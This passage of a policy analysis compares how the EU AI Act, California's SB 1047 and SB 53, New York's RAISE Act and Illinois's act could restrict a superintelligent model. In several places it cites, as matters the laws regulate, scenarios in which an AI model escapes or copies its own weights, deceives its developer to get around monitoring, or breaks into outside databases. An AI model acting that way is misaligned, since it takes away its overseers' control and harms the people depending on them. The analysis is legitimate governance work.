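The model duties have applied since August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before then. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models itself, request changes, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

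*Article 93* gives the European Commission the power closest to a ban. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider restrict the release of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply, so in practice the request is close to an order. The AI Office may first hold a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

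These powers would probably be enough to remove a superintelligent model from the EU market, but they are much weaker at stopping a company from building one. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the supply of a model, and Article 93 doesn't mention stopping a training run or deleting weights. The Commission can also request "mitigation measures", and it could argue that a pause in development is one of them. But it can request these measures only after its own evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, so there must already be a model to evaluate.

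The Commission also has to act against one provider at a time. If it had one company's model withdrawn, a competitor could keep developing a similar one until the Commission opened a separate case. Recalling a model with downloadable weights would achieve little, since people could keep their copies. A company that valued its model more than its European customers could leave the EU market and continue its work elsewhere.

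The Code goes further than Article 93 by covering development. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable risk levels based on capabilities, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, leave a margin for error, and justify these choices to the AI Office. A company close to building superintelligence would have to explain why the risk of losing control was acceptable, but the Code doesn't rule out that conclusion in advance.

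Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules. Companies still largely decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible but still leave them to the companies. A ban on superintelligence would need more, because at least one limit would have to be the same for every company, whatever its own risk assessment concluded.

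## What did California's SB 1047 attach its duties to, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from using or releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause a catastrophe. A California court could have overruled a developer's decision about how much risk to accept, whereas the EU's Code of Practice leaves that decision to each company. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill with the backing of three advocacy groups. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

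### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has two tests for a "covered model". A newly trained model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A covered model that is fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, counts as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers estimate these costs from the average market price of cloud computing when the training starts.

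The 200-billion-parameter model takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the bill's compute threshold. The trillion-parameter model passes the compute test, but whether it passes the cost test depends on the price of chips. If an H100 runs at half its peak speed, as in the European Commission's example, training the model takes about 67 million chip-hours. The bill would apply at $2 an hour, when training costs $135 million, but not at $1 an hour, when it costs $67 million.

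From 2027 a state agency could have changed the two compute thresholds, but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a defence of the bill, Zvi Mowshowitz expected computing to become so cheap that the agency could in effect only raise the compute thresholds. At $1 a chip-hour, for example, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with fewer operations would cost too little to qualify, even if the agency cut its compute threshold to 10^25.

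The bill placed almost all its duties on the developer, which it defined as whoever did the initial training or a fine-tuning run above the second threshold. It also required companies that rented out very large clusters of chips to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut that customer's machines down.

### Changed copies and copies inside products

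An earlier version of the bill exempted "derivative models" from most of its requirements, and even an exact copy counted as a derivative. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a developer could have avoided those requirements by training a model and copying it to other hardware. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both the covered model and its derivatives. The final text lists four kinds of derivative.

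| Covered model derivative | Example based on the trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| An unmodified copy | The same weights on a second set of servers |
| A copy that someone has modified after training, other than by fine-tuning | A copy with its safeguards removed, or with access to a browser |
| A copy that someone has fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | A copy that a drug company trains for another 2 × 10^25 operations |
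| A copy combined with other software | The chat page, or the team of a hundred agents |

Most engineers would use the term "AI system" for a copy of a model that has new tools or is combined with other software. Because the bill covered such copies, its duties extended to systems, even though its trigger was based on models. The developer of the trillion model would have had to plan tests for the team of a hundred agents as well as for the bare weights.

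If another firm built the agents, the original developer would still have had to consider them, but the other firm would have had almost no duties. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, a company that was neither a developer nor a cluster operator had no obligations, apart from a rule against contractors punishing whistleblowers. In the EU, the firm would have its own duties as the provider of an AI system.

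The clause on fine-tuning seems to contain a drafting mistake. Wiener added the $10 million figure in August so that people doing small fine-tuning runs would never count as developers. But the same figure appears in the definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, so it isn't clear that anyone is responsible for it. Mowshowitz assumes that the original developer is. A court might well have agreed, since the June text had no cost condition in that definition and the bill's closing provisions call for a liberal interpretation.

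Jeremy Howard, who helped develop an early method of training language models, argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) that the bill should regulate systems, because weights do no harm until someone runs them as part of a system. He proposed covering any deployed system whose models together exceeded the compute threshold, including systems a company ran only internally. He later added that, according to the Assembly committee, the bill's definition of AI was always meant for systems. The final text defines "artificial intelligence" as a kind of machine-based system but does not define "artificial intelligence model", which leaves much the same gap as in the AI Act.

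### Duties before training

Before it began to train a covered model, a developer had to protect the model from theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy and derivative of the model under its control. Finally, it had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version and put senior staff in charge of following it.

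The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the act would be a serious enough crime for a person to commit, and other harms of comparable severity. The tests had to allow for later modifications and for the model's possible use in creating another covered model. The developer also had to state the conditions under which it would shut everything down.

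An earlier version of the bill would have exempted developers from most of these duties if they could show, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model that it hasn't trained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the exemption confusing and removed it.

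### The bar on use and release

The next set of duties applied before the developer released the model, or used it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make harmful actions traceable to the model.

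The bill prohibited a developer from using or releasing a model or its derivatives if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An earlier draft required developers to "refrain" from releasing such models, but the committee worried that this only obliged them to try, so it substituted a plain prohibition. The June version covered commercial and public use, and the final version added internal use so that a company couldn't avoid the prohibition by keeping a dangerous model for its own engineers.

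The bill's prohibition was conditional, because no amount of compute or capability made a model illegal in itself. Adding safeguards could also change whether a model was lawful. The same weights might be lawful behind an API, where the developer can filter requests and cut off customers, but unlawful as a download.

To comply with the prohibition, the developer of the trillion model would have had to know what the model could do with the best tools and fine-tuning that others might give it. It would also have had to know how much a malicious person could learn elsewhere, because the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without such a model. Finally, it would have had to estimate how often people would try to misuse the model and how often its safeguards would fail.

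Even so, the developer would have had to guess which risks a court would find unreasonable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. Courts apply similar standards to drivers and doctors, but in those cases they can draw on a long history of accidents, and no AI model had yet caused anything like a critical harm.

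The prohibition also made no explicit exception for honest mistakes. On a literal reading, a developer that tested carefully but missed a dangerous capability would have broken the law, but a court would probably have considered what the developer could have foreseen.

A company could have trained a superintelligent model and tested it for as long as the evaluation was reasonable before the bar applied. Until then, the company would only have had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If the model had copied itself to outside computers during testing, the shutdown capability might not have helped, because it was required to cover only copies the developer controlled.

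### Audits, incidents and penalties

Once a model was in use, SB 1047 would have required the developer to review its safeguards every year and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor annually. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Such incidents included the theft or escape of the model's weights, or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

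The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For the trillion model at $2 a chip-hour, those limits are about $13 million and $40 million. The court could also award damages, which would probably be far larger after a catastrophe.

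When there was no harm or imminent threat, the main remedy was an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The June draft expressly allowed a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights. Calvin, who wrote *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that after the August amendments, the bill no longer mentioned deletion or full shutdown as remedies. The final text still allowed any other relief the court considered appropriate.

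### The objections and the sponsors' answers

Lawmakers amended the bill repeatedly, so it matters which version a critic had read. The last large set of changes, in August, included proposals from the AI company Anthropic (Silicon Republic, *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, 2024).

Supporters of open weights objected most to the shutdown duty, because a company that has published its weights can't switch off other people's copies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained in early August that the duty applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it. The wording at the time supported this reading, and the final text added "controlled by a developer" to exclude copies outside the developer's control. Mowshowitz regards the result as a risky special exemption for open models, since nobody could shut such a model down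 in an emergency.

The amendment did not change the bar on release, which was a bigger problem for open models. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so the developer would have had to judge the model without those safeguards. Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote after the August amendments that the bill would still push developers towards closed models. They added that the bill would achieve little, because a developer in another state could publish a similar model and Californians could download it.

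Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* objected that open-source software has long depended on developers' ability to disclaim liability. That is true, but little open-source software risks mass casualties, and the prohibition applied only to models that risked them or similarly grave harm. The more realistic problem was that a cautious company, unsure how a court would apply the prohibition, would keep a harmless model closed.

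Critics also thought it unfair to hold a developer liable for what others did to its model. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model that repeated the government's position on Taiwan and the Uyghurs. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time, and it then gave quite different answers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had a similar doubt. It cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. By the usual formula, fine-tuning the trillion model on that much text takes

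6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^5) = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is 25 million times less than the amount at which responsibility would pass to whoever did the fine-tuning. The committee wasn't sure that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications.

The sponsors responded by narrowing the harms for which a developer could be liable. According to Calvin, a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The bill also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

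A similar change dealt with an example in From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, in which a criminal uses a model to write emails that link to malware. The final text excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to what the other software could do. Writing ordinary emails probably wouldn't count as a material contribution. These changes made the liability fairer, but a developer still had to predict what strangers could turn its model into.

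A venture capital firm and several supporters of open-source AI objected to the compute test. The firm, Andreessen Horowitz, expected the test to cover more and more start-ups because the compute used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. It compared the test to 1990s export controls that would have treated a modern smartphone as a supercomputer. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI also told Wiener that the thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

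The sponsors could cite the agency's power to update the compute figures and the fixed $100 million floor, which would have exempted developers of smaller models. But the floor would also have exempted the developer of a cheap but dangerous model, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged. The committee noted that only the legislature could lower the floor.

### Newsom's veto

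In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified. His main objection was that the bill attached its duties only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so.

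He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument in June, complaining that the bill regulated AI technology instead of high-risk applications.

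Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan's weak model with dangerous biological knowledge would have taken far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But that is a reason to add another trigger for such models, not to leave the largest ones without rules in the meantime.

Newsom's argument about where people use a system fits some harms much better than others. It makes sense for a tool that ranks job applicants, and the EU's high-risk rules already work this way. But someone can ask for help with a biological weapon on an ordinary chat page, and a thief who steals a model's weights can use them for purposes the developer never intended. A law that followed Newsom's criterion would fail to cover many of the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

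The veto message also treats the bill's trigger as the whole bill. A model's size and cost determined whether its developer had to write a protocol and run tests, but whether the developer could release it depended on the risk of critical harm, including from systems built on it. A company that wanted to use a covered model only to summarise emails would have had the burden of paying for the tests and audits, but it could have gone ahead if the tests found no unreasonable risk.

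Lofgren and Eshoo made a better argument against the bar, writing that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were still badly underdeveloped. Although a developer can obey a duty to run the best available tests even if they are poor, it can't reliably obey a prohibition that depends on their results. A ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness if it applied only after tests showed that a model was superintelligent.

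When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he set up a working group on frontier models, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53. He signed SB 53, the successor bill, in September 2025.

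## How do SB 53 and the RAISE Act attach duties to developers?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force in California since 1 January 2026. It requires companies that train very large models to publish information about them, and the bigger companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Unlike SB 1047, it does not prohibit using or releasing a dangerous model. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which did include such a prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and they replaced most of it with California's text.

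### From foundation model to large frontier developer

According to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner.

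The developer of the trillion-parameter model is therefore a frontier developer. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model has no duties under SB 53 unless it has also trained a larger model. SB 1047 could have stopped covering the trillion-parameter model if chip prices fell, but SB 53 has no cost test.

The operations that count include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) and other material modifications by the developer. Suppose the company had trained the trillion model on only 15 trillion tokens. The initial run would have taken

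6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just under the threshold. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model.

All these definitions rest on the term "artificial intelligence model", which SB 53 defines as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words to define an AI system. Read literally, California's definition of a "model" could therefore include the chat page and the team of a hundred agents. This reading would hardly affect which developers the law covers, because adding scaffolding to a model doesn't increase its training compute. But it would make it harder for a developer to argue that the law covers only models and that its risk assessments can therefore ignore the agents.

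A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run for which it intends to use enough computation. If it also has enough revenue, it needs a published safety framework from the first day of the run.

The wording is less clear about unfinished models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the trillion model would pass that figure only on the 24th day of a four-week run. If the model did something dangerous in the second week, the developer could argue that it wasn't yet a frontier model and that there was nothing to report. A court might well reject the argument, since the definition of a frontier developer implies that a planned model counts. Drafters of a ban could avoid the problem by using planned compute in every definition.

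The revenue test leaves out some well-funded companies. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors and train the trillion model without selling anything. With no revenue in the previous year, it would have only the lighter duties, unless a parent company or other affiliate had large sales. A company that meant to build superintelligence before launching any product would be in the same position.

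SB 53 also places no duties on companies that only build on someone else's model. This exempts a software firm that buys access to the trillion model and turns it into a team of agents, much as under SB 1047. Even a firm that bought the weights outright wouldn't be a frontier developer if it did no training of its own.

### What each developer must do

Some duties apply to every frontier developer, and others only to large ones.

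| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
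| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report contains mostly what a company would publish anyway. It gives the developer's website and a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and say how far it involved outside evaluators. A company can put all this in a "system card" or a "model card", which SB 53 treats as equivalent.

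SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Protected employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

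These rules also cover dangers from foundation models of any size. If one company made both example models, its safety staff could report a catastrophic risk from the 200-billion model, even though that model is too small for the transparency rules.

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that could be fined. The start-up with no sales must still report incidents and publish a transparency report, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for any violation.

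### A model that evades control

SB 53 is mainly concerned with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

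- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 1047 dealt with uncontrolled models mainly through the serious crimes they might commit. SB 53 lists evading control separately, so a large frontier developer has to consider it even if it can't say what crime an escaped model would commit. The developer's framework must specifically cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

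Evading control is the part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk closest to the fear behind a superintelligence ban, but it counts only if it also threatens harm on the required scale from a single incident. A model that escaped and gradually gained influence over companies and governments, without causing any one disaster, would be hard to fit into the definition. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, from information that is publicly available elsewhere, and from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

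The incidents that developers must report form a narrower category. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury
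- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

This list leaves out many serious warning signs. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is implementing SB 53, mentions models that have gained unauthorised access to external databases. A developer wouldn't have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed far below $1 billion and the model hadn't deceived the developer. It also wouldn't have to report that a thief had copied the trillion model's weights until someone was injured as a result. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it is already a reportable security breach if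 a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

An incident report may also leave the cause unclear. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) criticises state laws for requiring incident reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. After a loss of control, investigators would need records of what the model did, but the company might already have deleted them under its ordinary data policy.

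### Limits that the company writes itself

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what must happen when a model reaches one.

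The company does have to follow its own framework. If the framework says the company won't release a model that can give expert help with biological weapons, releasing one could bring a penalty. Before SB 53, a company could break such a promise with little legal risk. But the rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It apparently doesn't have to wait before acting on the new version, so it could drop a promise, release the model the next day and publish its justification nearly a month later. Public criticism might deter the company, but SB 53 gives the state no power to block the change.

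GovAI describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, while enabling government bodies to verify the companies' claims. The statute relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of some risk assessments, but SB 53 doesn't give it power to inspect a company or test a model.

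Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that no rule sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. A company about to release a superintelligent model would have to publish an account of the risks, but SB 53 would not prevent the release if the account was honest and the release was consistent with the company's framework.

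The legislature partly accepted the objection in Newsom's veto message that small models can be dangerous too. In SB 53's opening findings, it says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

California's Department of Technology must also review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute thresholds itself. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will apply to them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify whom it covers. These would be good criteria for a ban as well. Developers can generally tell before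 training whether they will cross a compute threshold, but outsiders usually have to estimate the compute used. A company's revenue is easier to check, but it is a poor guide to what the company is building.

### The RAISE Act of June 2025

New York's original bill was much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classed a model as a frontier model if it met SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs.

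The bill also counted a model as a frontier model if it was made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model and the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, so that it gains similar capabilities. Suppose the company trained its 200-billion-parameter model on outputs from the trillion-parameter model. At $2 a chip-hour, this would cost about $20 million, so the smaller model would be covered even though its 1.8 × 10^25 operations are less than a fifth of the ordinary threshold.

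This clause addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, since a company can train one model with a lot of compute and then pass much of its ability to another trained with less. But the clause applied only to models with "similar or equivalent capabilities", which left room for dispute about how much weaker a model must be to escape the law. It also covered only models distilled from one that had passed the 10^26 test, so it would have missed a model distilled from the 200-billion version.

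More importantly, the bill applied only to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A rival that distilled the trillion model for $20 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer, so it would have had no duties. The clause therefore mainly stopped companies already covered by the bill from leaving out their smaller models.

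The bill required a large developer to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, keep detailed test records and put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a frontier model. It also prohibited the developer from deploying the model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included the developer's own use, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

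The protocol had to describe tests for what could happen if someone modified the model, combined it with other software, ran it with more computing power or used it to create another frontier model. The regulated object therefore included the working system, as in SB 1047.

Unlike SB 1047, the New York bill didn't require a safety protocol before training began. A company training its first frontier model would have had no duties until it had finished, because the bill defined a large developer as someone who "has trained" such a model. After that, the Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court could also have issued an injunction to stop a deployment.

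### What the amendment removed

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. She objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that her signature was conditional on an agreement with lawmakers to amend the bill. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

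On paper, New York seems to have prohibited the deployment of unreasonably dangerous frontier models for eight days in March 2026. The original RAISE Act was to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it. The law firm Alston & Bird gives that date as 19 March, and the amendment that postponed the act didn't become law until 27 March.

The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the original article with one that largely copies SB 53. It drops the bar on deployment, the distillation clause, the general duty to put appropriate safeguards in place and the detailed list of what tests must cover. A company's own use of a model no longer counts as deployment. The maximum penalties fall to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the act no longer mentions injunctions.

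The RAISE Act also adopts California's narrower definition of an incident. Its June text would have required a developer to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A model breaking into an outside database might well have met that test.

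Hochul had a point about specificity, since the prohibition was as vague as the one in SB 1047. But lawmakers could have made it more specific, for example by listing tests that a model had to pass. Instead, they removed it, and the new text leaves each company to define its own thresholds.

The amended RAISE Act covers more than the original in some respects. It drops the $100 million cost test. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100, and now lists evading control separately. A frontier developer can also have duties from the start of training. These changes widen what a company must examine and disclose, but they don't give New York a way to stop the company from deploying a model.

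### What New York requires beyond California

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In New York, a large frontier developer must also describe its framework "in detail", a phrase that doesn't appear in the equivalent passage of SB 53. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

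The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large frontier developers. The office can make rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident, so it could fill some of the gaps that LaRoche identifies without new legislation. It probably can't use rulemaking to restore the bar on deployment, which lawmakers had just repealed.

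For anyone designing a ban, New York's most interesting addition is that a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years.

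This is a register and not a licence, because the act lists no safety grounds for the office to reject a statement. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid costs. But the rule makes it unlawful for a company to develop a frontier model in New York until it has met a condition. A licensing law could use the same structure with a much harder condition, such as proof that the company could control the finished model, and a complete ban would prohibit development unconditionally.

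The rule would still apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company could avoid it by training its model elsewhere and keeping it out of the state. That would inconvenience a company with New York customers, but not one that didn't want customers yet.

### Illinois and the next proposals

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state to impose such duties on large AI developers and the first to require annual independent audits. The act uses essentially the same trigger as the other two states' laws. The engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, contains the thresholds of 10^26 operations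 and $500 million in revenue, and the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the signed act as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed text, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

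An outside auditor could catch a company ignoring its own framework, a violation that California's regulators might not discover. But the auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that set weak limits and followed them could receive a good report on a dangerous model.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws. Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good reason not to write detailed safety tests into a statute. It is a weaker argument against a fixed limit on something as consequential as superintelligence, because a disclosure law can reveal that a company is getting close to it but can't make the company stop.

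California may soon go beyond disclosure. On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed emergency shutdown powers over AI, baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). SB 1047 also dealt with shutdowns and outside audits, but had no similar cap. The cap would limit an activity inside the company, and lawmakers would have to decide how to measure that activity, since AI already does some of the work of building new models and neither training compute nor revenue measures how much.

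### The state laws side by side

The Illinois row follows the engrossed text, with the starting dates of the signed act.

| Law | Trigger | Duty-holder | Regulated object | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million | The developer, with some duties for operators of large computing clusters | The model and its derivatives, including products built on it | Before training, before use or release, yearly and after incidents |
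| SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Frontier developers and large frontier developers | The company's risk management and disclosures for its frontier models | From the start of training, at release, during internal use and after incidents |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distillation from such a model above $5 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The model, including its use with other software or more computing power | Before deployment, including the developer's own use, then yearly and after incidents |
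| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus a register of large frontier developers | Same as SB 53, plus a filing before development, deployment or operation in New York |
| Illinois act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus a register and an audit of compliance | Filing from 2027, with the framework and yearly audits from 2028; also at release, during internal use and after incidents |

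## Do these laws reach a model that is never released?

A company can use a new model for months before releasing it. OpenAI ran GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, according to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025). A company could also keep a model to itself permanently. If a ban on superintelligence applied only at release, a company could build a superintelligent model and use it internally without breaking the ban.

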